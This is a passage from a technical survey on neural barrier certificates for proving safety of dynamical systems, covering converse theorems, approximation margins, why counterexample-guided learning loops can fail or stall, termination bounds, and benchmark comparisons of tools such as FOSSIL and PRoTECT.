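Liu proves a slightly stronger result by a different method. He shows that the closure of the disturbed reachable set attracts nearby trajectories, so by known theorems there is a Lyapunov function W that is zero on this set and decreases along trajectories outside it. The certificate is B = W − c for a small constant c. It remains valid under every disturbance smaller than the one the system was assumed to withstand, whereas Ratschan's theorem guarantees only Ḃ < 0 for the undisturbed system. Liu's result also covers discrete time, and some unbounded reachable sets if f is globally Lipschitz.

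Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, allow the safe set to be unbounded and the tolerated disturbance to vary from state to state. Their systems may also have several possible directions of motion at one state, so the crossing time can jump and they have to smooth it differently. Maghenem and Sanfelice drop robustness and let B depend on time. For a locally Lipschitz system whose solutions exist for all time, with a closed initial set, they define B(t, x) as the smallest distance to X₀ along the backward trajectory from x over the last t units of time. This B exists for every such safe system, but a network would have to represent it over unlimited time.

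Other results cover systems with a control input. In *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, Mestres and Cortés (2024) start with a set in which some controller is known to keep the state. If the set is closed and bounded, an earlier theorem shows that any function describing it with a nonzero gradient on the boundary is a control barrier function. For unbounded sets, Mestres and Cortés show that only some such functions qualify. These theorems do not address how to find a suitable set, which is most of the work when only X₀ and Xᵤ are given. In *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) prove that separate functions for safety and stability are strictly compatible exactly when a single function can certify both. For random systems, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*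 (2026) gives a converse theorem for reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe set.

### How close a network has to be

A strict certificate leaves room for error. Suppose X, X₀ and Xᵤ are closed and bounded. Then some b > 0 is small enough that B ≥ b on Xᵤ and Ḃ ≤ −b wherever |B| ≤ b. Subtracting b/2 from B gives a certificate with margin m = b/2 in all three conditions:

1. B ≤ −m on X₀.
2. B ≥ m on Xᵤ.
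3. Ḃ ≤ −m wherever |B| ≤ m.

Let N be a network whose value and gradient are both within η of those of B at every state in X, and let F be an upper bound on ‖f‖. If η < m, then N is at most −m + η < 0 on X₀ and at least m − η > 0 on Xᵤ. Where N = 0, |B| is at most η, so the third margin applies and

Ṅ = Ḃ + (∇N − ∇B)·f ≤ −m + ηF.

This is negative if η < m/F. The network is therefore a barrier certificate whenever

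η < min(m, m/F).

For the spring, the certificate B = x² + xy + y² − 1 has a margin above 0.6 on both the initial disc and the unsafe strip. Since Ḃ = −(B + 1), Ḃ is at most −0.5 wherever |B| ≤ 0.5, so m = 0.5. The speed ‖f‖ reaches its maximum of √20 ≈ 4.47 at the corner (2, 2). An error below 0.11 in value and gradient is therefore small enough. A gradient error of up to 0.28 is also small enough, because the gradient error matters only where |B| < 0.5, and ‖f‖ stays below √3 there.

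Closeness in value alone is not enough. The function

N = x² + xy + y² − 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x)

is within 0.01 of the valid certificate everywhere. At (0, 1), N is exactly 0, but the ripple contributes 10 to the Lie derivative, so Ṅ = −1 + 10 = 9 and the candidate is invalid. A learner that fitted only the values of a known certificate could produce such a function, and a plot of N would hardly show the ripple.

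### What universal approximation provides

Universal approximation theorems state that large enough networks can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) uses the familiar version for networks with one hidden layer. Barrier certificates need a version in which the network's gradient also approximates the function's gradient. *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) uses a 1991 theorem of this kind by Hornik, which covers smooth activations such as tanh. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) uses a similar result for the activation max(0, z)², which, unlike ReLU, has a continuous derivative.

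Together with Ratschan's theorem and the margin argument, this proves that every robustly safe system that meets his conditions has a neural barrier certificate.

A Lyapunov function must be zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state nearby, so its margin vanishes at the equilibrium and a small approximation error there can make it invalid. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) builds a separately certified function into the network to control its behaviour near the equilibrium. A barrier certificate avoids this problem because condition 3 applies only on the boundary, and a strict certificate rules out equilibria there.

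The choice of activation can rule out a certificate regardless of the number of neurons. A network with only linear activations computes a linear function, whose boundary is a straight line, and no straight line works for the spring. After scaling, such a function is B = x + by − d. To separate the disc from the strip it needs d ≥ 0.5 and 1.5 − 2|b| > d, so |b| < 0.5. The line then meets the top edge of the square, y = 2, at some x between −0.5 and 1.5. There

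Ḃ = 2 − b(x + 2) > 2 − 0.5·3.5 = 0.25,

so condition 3 fails. Polynomial activations have a milder form of the same limit, because with the depth fixed, extra neurons do not raise the degree.

The theorems guarantee that a large enough network works but do not say how large, and the error bound is a poor guide to the size needed. A ReLU network has a constant gradient on each linear piece, while the gradient of B varies across the square. Keeping the gradient error below 0.11 across the square takes at least 1,200 pieces, because the gradients of B fill an area of 48 and each piece can cover only a disc of radius 0.11, which has an area of at most 0.04.

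Yet seven pieces are enough for a valid certificate. In the coordinates u = x + y/2 and v = √3·y/2, the certificate's ellipse becomes the unit circle. The state turns about the origin at a rate of √3/2 while its distance from the origin shrinks at a rate of 1/2. On each side of a regular k-sided polygon drawn around the circle, the turning moves the state outward fastest at one end, at a speed of (√3/2)·tan(π/k), while the shrinking moves it inward at 1/2. The inward speed is greater whenever k is at least seven. The corners of the seven-sided polygon are 1.11 from the origin, between the initial set, which extends to 0.61, and the unsafe set, which starts at 1.30. A ReLU network can compute the corresponding function exactly, as the maximum of seven linear functions.

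Rickard and colleagues rely on "a sufficiently expressive neural network" to satisfy the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets. Universal approximation theorems justify assuming that such a network exists, but a user has no general way to tell in advance whether a particular network is large enough. The theorems also provide no method for finding the weights, so training can still miss a certificate that the network can represent.

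## Why the loop can fail although a certificate exists

The counterexample loop may run forever even when the system has a barrier certificate that the chosen network can represent. This can happen with only one state variable and one adjustable weight.

### A run that never ends

Let ẋ = −x, with state space [0, 4], initial set [0, 1] and unsafe set [3, 4]. Every trajectory moves toward zero, so the system is safe. The learner may choose any candidate B = x − p with p between 0 and 4. Condition 1 requires p ≥ 1 and condition 2 requires p < 3. On the boundary x = p the Lie derivative is −p, so condition 3 holds for every p > 0. Every p in [1, 3) therefore gives a valid certificate, which is half of the learner's range.

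Suppose the learner always picks the smallest p that fits its samples, and the verifier checks the initial set first, as the one by Peruffo and colleagues does. If B is positive somewhere on that set, the verifier returns the state halfway between p and 1.

With no samples yet, the learner picks p = 0. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 1/2, where B = 1/2. To make B(1/2) ≤ 0, the learner moves to p = 1/2. The next counterexample is 3/4, so p becomes 3/4, and the following rounds give 7/8 and 15/16. After k counterexamples p = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is below 1 for every k. The loop never produces a certificate, even though every counterexample is genuine and every new candidate satisfies the constraints from all earlier counterexamples.

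In double precision, rounding would end this run after 54 counterexamples, when p reaches exactly 1. But that count depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. A verifier that always returned the next representable number above p would need more than 10¹⁸ rounds. A solver with exact arithmetic, such as Z3, has no smallest step, so rounding would never end the run.

The loop succeeds if the learner must satisfy the initial-set condition with a margin, for example B ≤ −0.1 at each initial sample. The counterexample 0.5 then forces p = 0.6, the next one, 0.8, forces p = 0.9, and 0.95 forces p = 1.05, which is valid. Whichever states the verifier returns, at most ten counterexamples in the initial set are needed, because each one lies above p and therefore raises p by more than 0.1.

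The loop also succeeds if the learner always picks the midpoint of the allowed range, since it then starts at p = 2 and finishes at once. This works for wider ranges too. If p could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the first candidate would be 50, which fails on the unsafe set. Each counterexample rules out the midpoint and everything on one side of it, so the range at least halves each time. The remaining range always contains all the valid values, which span a width of 2, so at most five candidates can fail.

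### Separate causes of failure

In this example, the loop fails because each counterexample removes too few candidates. Other runs fail for different reasons, and adding counterexamples does not always help.

The network class may contain no certificate. If the initial set is changed to [−1, 1] and the unsafe set to |x| ≥ 3, with state space [−4, 4], the system is still safe, and B = x² − 4 proves it. But no function of the form B = x − p does, because B(1) ≤ 0 requires p ≥ 1 and B(−3) > 0 requires p < −3. A learner that solves inequalities exactly would detect this from the two samples x = 1 and x = −3. Gradient descent would settle at a positive loss, which looks just like unfinished training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues justify the use of networks by universal approximation, but a run trains one network of a fixed size, which may be too small to represent a certificate.

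Training may also miss a certificate that the network can represent. For the original sets, B = ReLU(x − q) − 0.5 is valid whenever 0.5 ≤ q < 2.5. If training starts at q = 5, the neuron outputs zero at every state in [0, 4], so B is −0.5 everywhere. The loss penalises the unsafe samples, but a small change in q doesn't change B at any of them, so the gradient is zero and q stays at 5. Adding more unsafe states from the verifier doesn't change the gradient, and only a restart with a different q would help. A network with many neurons is less likely to get stuck so completely, but training can still settle on weights that don't give a valid certificate.

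The slow progress in the opening example also occurs in practice. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015), in *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*, report that their first version of the loop failed on most of their benchmarks. The solvers kept returning states and candidates close to earlier ones, so the counterexamples accumulated. To remedy this, they searched for a state that violates a condition by at least γ, and lowered γ step by step to zero when no such state existed. For B = x − p, the largest violation on the initial set is always at x = 1, and that single counterexample leads directly to the valid value p = 1.

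The verifier may reject a valid candidate or run out of time. The conclusion of *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* notes that the loop is still limited in scale.

### What an algorithm can decide

The loop would be unnecessary if a program could always decide whether one choice of weights satisfies the conditions at every state. Ratschan notes that this question becomes undecidable once the formulas may contain sine.

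Since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, a formula with sines can express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. No algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation, so none can decide every formula with sines. The encoding needs variables with an unlimited range, so it does not work in dReal, which restricts each variable to a bounded interval.

If the network's activations, the vector field and the sets are all polynomial, an algorithm can in principle determine whether a given architecture contains a certificate. Such a network computes a function that is polynomial in its weights as well as in the state, so the division into finitely many cells from the section on SMT solvers also works when the weights are unknown.

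The doubly exponential complexity makes this useless for networks. The formula for the ten-neuron network from the section on interval analysis has 43 variables, including the network's 41 weights and constants, and Ratschan says that existing procedures handle only a few variables.

For the sum-of-squares method from the first section, *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) studies the condition Ḃ ≤ λB with a fixed λ, on bounded sets. By a theorem of Putinar, a polynomial that is strictly positive on such a set always has a sum-of-squares proof of some degree. So if a polynomial certificate satisfies all its conditions with strict inequality, raising the degrees step by step will eventually reach a convex program that has a solution. Nobody knows the necessary degree in advance, but the search cannot get stuck in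 a local minimum, as gradient descent on a network can.

Without slack, even this guarantee can fail. Wu and colleagues give the example ẋ = x with unsafe set x ≤ −1 and an initial set that they write as x³ ≥ 0. The function B = −x is a valid certificate, but to prove condition 1 the method needs sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with

x = σ₀ + x³·σ₁.

At x = 0 this gives σ₀ = 0. A sum of squares has slope 0 wherever it vanishes, so the right-hand side has slope 0 at x = 0. The left-hand side has slope 1 there, so no such proof exists at any degree.

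### Verifiers that reject valid certificates

A δ-complete solver can keep the loop from ending after the learner has found a certificate, as Edwards and colleagues acknowledge. In the opening example, suppose the learner has reached p = 1. The verifier searches for a state in [0, 1] with x − 1 > 0, and none exists. But x = 1 satisfies the weakened query x − 1 ≥ −δ, so the solver may return it. Since B(1) = 0 already meets the requirement, the learner keeps p = 1, and the verifier may return the same state in every later round.

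Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, describe the same problem in a solver that searches for the coefficients and checks them in one procedure. A spurious counterexample rules out no coefficients, so the search stops making progress. They prevent this by searching only for violations of at least ε, using a solver tolerance δ′ smaller than ε. Any state the solver returns then violates the condition by at least ε − δ′, so it is a genuine counterexample. In their experiments ε is 0.99δ and δ′ is 0.98δ, where δ is the tolerance of the overall answer.

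With this stricter query, the solver misses violations smaller than ε. For example, it would accept p = 1 − ε/2, although B is then slightly positive at x = 1. The loop therefore needs a margin in the barrier conditions themselves, or a separate exact check at the end.

Verifiers that evaluate a condition on a grid can also reject valid candidates, because they require the condition to hold with a margin. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, analyses a loop that looks for contraction metrics, which are ways of measuring distance, possibly different at each state, under which neighbouring trajectories move closer together. His verifier uses the steepness rule from the section on unknown equations and accepts a candidate only when the condition holds with a margin of Lτ at every grid point, where L is the steepness bound and every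 state lies within τ of a grid point.

For B = x − p on the initial set, with grid points 0, 0.5 and 1, this rule has L = 1 and τ = 0.25, so it requires B ≤ −0.25 at each point. Suppose the learner trains for a margin of only 0.1 and arrives at p = 1.1. The candidate is valid and its loss on the initial set is zero, but B(1) = −0.1 is above −0.25, so the verifier rejects it and returns x = 1. Adding that point to the training data doesn't change the candidate, because the loss there is already zero. Preciado calls the gap between the two margins the stall band.

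Training for a margin slightly above the one the verifier requires may not help, because the learner can reach that target just by scaling B. If it multiplies B by 3, B(1) becomes −0.3, but the steepness also becomes 3, and the verifier then requires a margin of 0.75. The learner can triple B again, and so on without end. Preciado shows that such a sequence exists for any family of candidates closed under scaling. This includes networks with an ordinary linear output layer, since multiplying the output weights scales B.

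Preciado divides the tested quantity by a measure of the metric's size, so that scaling the metric has no effect. Dividing a barrier certificate B by a bound on its gradient would do the same. This division and the adjusted margin address mechanisms that certainly exist, but the evidence that these mechanisms matter in practice is weak. In Preciado's matched experiments with polynomial metrics, neither remedy increased the number of certified runs.

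### Removing a ball of candidates each round

The margin in the opening example is a special case of a theorem by Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan. They look for control Lyapunov functions for systems whose controller switches between a few modes, but their general problem also covers barrier certificates. It requires that at every state of a closed and bounded region, at least one of several expressions is negative, where each expression is linear in the unknown coefficients. Condition 3 has this form because it requires B < 0, B > 0 or Ḃ < 0 at every state.

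Their modified loop has a stricter requirement at each counterexample, that one of the expressions be below −ε for a fixed ε > 0. For condition 3, the new candidate must satisfy B < −ε, B > ε or Ḃ < −ε at that state, which is the belt from the section on training.

Suppose a candidate with coefficients c fails at a state x, so that all the expressions there are at least 0. Let L bound how fast these expressions change with the coefficients. For any coefficients within ε/L of c, the expressions at x are still at least −ε, so those coefficients fail the new requirement too. The counterexample therefore removes a ball of radius η = ε/L around c. If the coefficients lie in a bounded box, the loop can remove only finitely many such balls, so it must end, either with a proof or with no candidates left.

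A certificate may exist even when no candidates are left, because ε may have been too large. In the opening example, suppose ε = 2.5, so the learner needs B ≤ −2.5 at initial samples and B ≥ 2.5 at unsafe ones. The counterexample 0.5 forces p = 3, but the next counterexample, x = 3, requires p ≤ 0.5, so no candidate is left. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan suggest halving ε and starting again. With ε = 1.25, the learner picks p = 1.75 and succeeds. Repeated halving finds a certificate whenever the box contains one that satisfies every condition with some slack, since ε eventually drops below that slack. If the box contains none, the halving can go on forever.

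The margin also lets the loop make progress on spurious counterexamples. At a state that only comes within δ of a violation, the expressions are at least −δ, so the counterexample still removes a ball of radius (ε − δ)/L, though that ball may contain valid candidates. In every experiment in the paper, the margins were at least ten times the solver's tolerance.

The main obstacle to applying the theorem to a trained network is the learner, which must either return a candidate that satisfies every accumulated requirement or establish that none exists. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan use Z3 for this, on formulas that are linear in the coefficients. Gradient descent guarantees neither outcome, and in the example with the inactive neuron it returns the same refuted candidate every time. Nonlinearity is a lesser obstacle, because a network with smooth activations also has some bound L on a bounded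 set of weights and states, so each counterexample still removes a ball.

In *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, Ravanbakhsh (2018) searches for certificates of safety as well as stability, but only within a family of parameterised functions chosen in advance.

### Cutting through the centre

The bound from this ball argument grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan give it as dᵐ for m coefficients, where d depends on the size of the box and on η. Cutting-plane methods do much better by generalising the midpoint rule from the opening example, but they need the set of valid coefficients to be convex.

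*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses such a method to prove stability. A ReLU network controls systems that follow a different linear rule in each of several regions. The network is part of the system, and the certificate is V = xᵀPx, where P is an unknown symmetric matrix. At any fixed state, the requirement that V decrease is a linear inequality in the entries of P, so each counterexample cuts the set of remaining matrices with a hyperplane.

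The learner proposes the analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the slacks. On an interval, this is the midpoint. The verifier solves a mixed-integer program to find the state with the largest violation. If the valid matrices form a convex set that contains a ball of radius ε, the loop ends after at most on the order of n³/ε² calls to the verifier, where n is the number of state variables. No margin is necessary. In one example with two state variables, the method took ten rounds.

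The method of Chen and colleagues is not guaranteed to terminate when no valid P exists, because the set of remaining candidates can keep shrinking without becoming empty. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, handle this case by fixing a radius γ in advance. They quote a bound on the number of queries their method needs to either find a valid point or prove that the valid set contains no ball of radius γ.

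The table compares the two kinds of bound when every weight lies between 0 and 1. For the margin rule, each failure removes every candidate whose weights are all within 0.1 of the failed candidate's. For cutting planes, γ is 0.1 and the figures come from the formula that Hsieh and colleagues quote.

| Unknown weights | Margin rule, at most | Cutting planes, about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,800 |
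| 11 | 10¹¹ | 117,000 |
| 41 | 10⁴¹ | 1.6 million |

These bounds are for the worst case, and real runs end much sooner. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's completed runs took between 1 and 36 rounds. Abate writes that the loop "surprisingly works" on many kinds of problem, which these bounds do not explain.

A trained network breaks the convexity assumption. The network for the spring from the first section has two squaring neurons, which compute x + y/2 and √3·y/2. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights but not the function, so both lists are valid. Halfway between them, both neurons compute 0.5x + 0.683y, and the result is

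B = 0.5·(x + 1.366y)² − 1.

The midpoint gives −1 at the unsafe state (1.5, −1.098), so it is not a certificate. Any flat cut that removes it also removes at least one of the two valid lists. Almost every network with a hidden layer has this symmetry, so a cutting-plane learner could discard certificates without detecting the loss.

One way to recover convexity is to freeze the hidden layer and train only the output weights. B is then linear in the remaining unknowns, and every requirement is too if the derivative condition is Ḃ ≤ λB with λ fixed. A network with ten neurons has eleven unknowns, as in the middle row of the table. The guarantee then covers only functions that the output layer can build from the frozen neurons, so a poor choice of hidden layer brings back the first cause of failure.

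### Unknown dynamics with a known steepness

Hsieh and colleagues also remove the need for equations. Their verifier can measure f at any state and uses a known Lipschitz bound L, meaning that the values of f at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. One measurement therefore bounds the Lie derivative in a neighbourhood of that state.

Suppose an engineer studying the system ẋ = −x doesn't know the equation but knows that f has Lipschitz constant L = 1, and measures f(2) = −2. For B = x − p, the Lie derivative equals f(x), which is at most −2 + |x − 2|. This bound is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 4, so this one measurement proves condition 3 for every candidate with p in that range.

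For Lyapunov functions, Hsieh and colleagues use counterexamples to choose where to sample next. They prove that the loop either finds a Lyapunov function in the chosen family or shows that the family contains none. They report needing a few thousand samples for systems with two or three variables, and in the best case less than 0.01% as many as an earlier method that spaced its samples evenly. That method had used nine million samples for one two-variable oscillator.

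The termination proof again relies on convexity, so it does not extend to a network with a trainable hidden layer. It also depends on a correct L, which the user must supply. Hsieh and colleagues list FOSSIL, the neural tool from the section on counterexamples, as having no termination guarantee in their comparison of related methods.

### Splitting the weights as well as the states

The solver of Kong and colleagues starts with a box of possible weights and uses each counterexample to shrink it, rather than proposing a single candidate. It does not require linearity or convexity.

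In the opening example the box is 0 ≤ p ≤ 4. The state x = 0.5 violates condition 1 for some p in the box, so the solver applies B(0.5) ≤ 0 and shrinks the box to 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 4. A local optimiser can first move the counterexample to x = 1, where the violation is larger, and the box then shrinks to 1 ≤ p ≤ 4 in one step. The unsafe state x = 3 reduces the box to 1 ≤ p ≤ 3. When no counterexample shrinks the box further, the solver splits it. The boxes keep getting smaller, so the procedure always ends.

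The answer is δ-complete, meaning that "unsat" proves that no weights in the original box satisfy the conditions, and "δ-sat" proves that some weights satisfy them to within δ. A δ-sat answer guarantees that the box contains a genuine certificate if the formula requires a margin m > δ in every condition, with a belt around the boundary for condition 3, because some weights in the box then have a margin of at least m − δ, which is positive. With this margin in the formula, unsat proves only that no weights in the box reach m.

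The theorem covers polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions, so in principle it applies to a tanh network with bounded weights. The only obstacle is computing time. For a pendulum with a quadratic Lyapunov function, the solver took 44 seconds to find three coefficients, with δ = 0.05 and a required margin of 0.5. A network has so many weights that the number of boxes becomes an obstacle, as it does in the interval search for coefficients. Kong and colleagues do not attempt a problem of that size.

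### Counting states instead of weights

Preciado's termination result avoids the number of weights altogether. Fix a grid of N states such that every state lies within τ of a grid point, and suppose a single steepness bound L holds for every candidate in the family. The learner trains for a margin of at least Lτ. Preciado assumes three more things:

- Some member of the family satisfies this margin at every point that may enter the training data.
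- The learner always returns a member that satisfies it at all the points collected so far.
- When the verifier rejects a candidate, it returns a grid point that violates the margin it demands.

Each candidate satisfies the margin at every grid point already in the data, so the verifier can reject it only by returning a grid point that is not yet in the data. There are N grid points, so the verifier can reject at most N candidates. The same argument should work for barrier certificates, because condition 3 with a belt of half-width β also requires a single quantity, the smaller of Ḃ and β − |B|, to stay negative.

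This theorem does not require the family to be linear or convex, so it comes closest to describing a neural loop. The common bound L requires bounded weights, which a designer can impose. The assumption about the learner is much harder to meet. Preciado says that his own learner, which runs the gradient method Adam for a limited number of steps, does not satisfy it, and neither does one that forces the weights back into a bounded set after training. Rounding is another difficulty, because a verifier that rounds cautiously may return a point already in the data without establishing a violation, and then the count no longer advances.

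The bound also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose the box extends from −2 to 2 along each axis and L is ten times the candidate's true slack. Preciado's formula then gives 30 grid points per axis for two variables, or 900 in all, and 50 per axis for six variables, or about 15.6 billion in all. He adds that the bound does not predict how long training takes in practice.

### What a failed run says about safety

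A run that ends without a certificate is not evidence that the system is unsafe. If ẋ = −x in the opening example is replaced with ẋ = x and everything else is kept, the system becomes unsafe, because the trajectory from 1 reaches 3 after about 1.1 units of time. The verifier still checks the initial set first, and that check does not involve f. The learner therefore goes through the same candidates, 0, 1/2, 3/4 and so on, and receives the same counterexamples in every round as it did for the safe system.

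If the loop ends because no candidates are left, the user learns more, but only that the family searched contains no certificate with the required margin. For example, the safe system ẋ = −x with initial set [−1, 1] and unsafe set |x| ≥ 3 has a quadratic certificate, but two samples are enough to rule out every candidate of the form B = x − p.

A safe system may have no barrier certificate of the strict form, and the spring without friction is an example. Edwards and colleagues write that such certificates "are known to exist for any system which is safe", but this claim needs the assumption of robust safety from the previous section. Without that assumption, the loop can fail on a safe system because no certificate exists, and not because of the network, the training or the verifier.

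Ratschan proposes searching for an unsafe trajectory alongside the search for a certificate, so that each search can learn from the other's failed attempts.

For robustly safe systems that meet the conditions of the converse theorem, there is a search that always succeeds. It lists all networks with rational weights, of every size, and checks them in parallel by interval analysis, giving each a little more time in every round. Some network on the list is a certificate with a margin, and its check finishes after finitely many box splits. But even with only four possible values per weight, a network with 41 weights has about 5 × 10²⁴ versions to check. Gradient descent tries very few of them and is not guaranteed to find a certificate.

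## What the experiments show

Researchers have tested neural barrier certificates mostly on small systems with known equations. Most published runs end with a valid certificate, but success rates depend heavily on the settings, and many test problems have very simple solutions.

### The first comparisons

In 2020 Peruffo and colleagues ran their counterexample loop on eight systems. On four of them, they compared it with the method of Zhao and colleagues, which does not learn from failed checks.

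| System | Variables | Loop: training | Loop: checking | Rounds | Zhao: training | Zhao: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 27.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 54.9 | 20.8 |
| Exponential | 2 | 13.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 234 | 11.3 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 19.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 3,165 | 1,003 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 64.3 | 0.02 | 2 | 1,731 | 635 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 8 | – | – |
| Linear | 4 | 76.8 | 0.17 | 2 | – | – |
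| Linear | 6 | 74.9 | 1.3 | 2 | – | – |
| Linear | 8 | 95.8 | 74.6 | 2 | – | – |

Peruffo and colleagues reran the competing method's training on their own laptop. The published code for that method did not include the checking step, so they took its checking times from the earlier paper, which had used much more powerful hardware. On the obstacle system, that checking time is 100,000 times longer than their own. Hardware cannot explain the gap, because the longer time came from the faster machine. A likelier reason is that the two solvers checked different functions. Peruffo and colleagues trained a single layer with linear and squared terms for this system, which is much easier to check than the competing method's network.

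These results give little evidence about the value of counterexamples. On the Darboux and obstacle systems, the first candidate passed, so the loop used no counterexamples. Five of the other systems needed a single round of feedback. Peruffo and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times and found a certificate every time. The number of rounds varied only on the hybrid system, where it averaged 1.9 and reached ten in the worst run.

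Ratschan's experiments, on eight systems with polynomial candidates, have the same limitation. For five of the systems, the first candidate was valid. Nearly all the computation went into finding candidates, which took 0.36 seconds with five variables, 7.4 seconds with seven and 1,341 seconds with nine. His program starts a simulation at every corner of the initial and unsafe boxes, so nine variables require 1,024 simulations, and the solver that fits the coefficients must satisfy a constraint for each simulation.

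### Four tools on thirteen systems

In May 2026, Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing their set-based training against three other tools. FOSSIL and SynNBC run counterexample loops, while PRoTECT computes polynomial certificates by sum-of-squares programming. They ran each tool ten times on each system. The table gives average times in seconds, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. A dash means the tool could not handle the problem.

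| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL rounds | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 11.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 17.4 | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | 8.3 | – | – |
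| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | – | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run and was the fastest tool on nine systems. FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four systems, including Exponential, where it was 190 times faster, so the paper is wrong to call it "consistently slower". The paper lists the dashes as 0% success, but they mostly mark problems whose equations or sets SynNBC and PRoTECT don't accept. Both tools succeeded in all ten runs on every problem they could handle. PRoTECT, the only tool that doesn't use a neural network, also beat FOSSIL on the linear systems with four and six variables, although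 its certificates still need an exact check.

FOSSIL failed only on the three systems where it needed the most rounds. On seven of the thirteen systems it averaged at most 1.3 rounds, so the feedback again made little difference on those.

With only ten runs per system, the success rates are uncertain. A tool that succeeds 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about 6% of the time, so 100% against 70% on one system is weak evidence of a difference. The totals are more informative, with FOSSIL failing in six of its 130 runs and set-based training in none of its 130. If six failures were distributed at random among all 260 runs, all six would be FOSSIL's only about 1.5% of the time.

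The linear systems also look harder here than in 2020, when all 100 runs took exactly two rounds. In the earlier versions with six and eight variables, the unsafe set lay outside the state space, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues moved it inside. The tool and its settings also changed, so the move may not be the only cause.

### Most of these systems have a linear certificate

FOSSIL's failures on the linear systems did not happen for lack of a certificate. In the version with eight variables,

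ẋ₁ = x₂, …, ẋ₇ = x₈,

ẋ₈ = −576x₁ − 2400x₂ − 4180x₃ − 3980x₄ − 2273x₅ − 800x₆ − 170x₇ − 20x₈.

All eight variables lie between 0.9 and 1.1 on the initial set and between −2.2 and −1.8 on the unsafe set. The coefficients are those of the polynomial

((s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 3)(s + 4))².

Dividing this polynomial by s + 1 gives a quotient with eight positive coefficients. Scaled to sum to 1, these coefficients are the weights of an average z of the eight variables, and z satisfies ż = −z. The function B = −z − 1 is then a barrier certificate, because it is at most −1.9 on the initial set and at least 0.8 on the unsafe set, and it is decreasing on the boundary B = 0, where z = −1 and so Ḃ = −ż = z = −1.

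The same construction works with four and six variables. If FOSSIL's networks could represent a linear function, then the loop missed an existing certificate in its failed runs. This may be because the certificate's weights differ greatly in size. In the average above, x₈ has a weight of only 1/7,200 because its rate of change contains large coefficients.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a single linear layer on eight of the thirteen systems, including every system with more than three state variables. So no successful run in their main comparison used a nonlinear network on a system with more than three state variables.

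Some problems with a reputation for difficulty also have linear certificates. The Darboux system is

ẋ = y + 2xy,  ẏ = −x + 2x² − y²,

with initial set 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 1 ≤ y ≤ 2 and unsafe set x + y² ≤ 0. According to Peruffo and colleagues, earlier work reported that methods based on convex programs failed on it even with polynomials of degree six. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* calls it a common benchmark for demonstrating how expressive neural certificates are. Yet a valid certificate is

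B = 0.8 − x − 1.7y.

It is at most −0.9 on the initial set and at least 0.077 on the unsafe set. Substituting x = 0.8 − 1.7y gives, on the boundary,

Ḃ = −4.726y² + 3.758y − 0.816,

which is never above −0.068.

The convex methods may have failed because they impose stronger conditions. This B violates Ḃ ≤ λB for every constant λ. The system is at rest at (0, 0), where B = 0.8, and at (−0.5, 1), where B = −0.4. Ḃ is 0 at both points, so λ would have to be 0. Ḃ would then have to be at most 0 everywhere, but it is 4.8 at (0, 2). A linear function is enough when the condition applies only on the boundary.

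The Exponential system, ẋ = e^(−x) + y − 1 and ẏ = −sin²x, is another example. In the version of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, both variables lie between −0.9 and −0.1 on the initial set and between 0.4 and 1 on the unsafe set. Since y never rises, the system is plainly safe. The function y − 0.2 just misses the strict condition, because its Lie derivative is zero at x = 0. Tilting the line slightly fixes this, and

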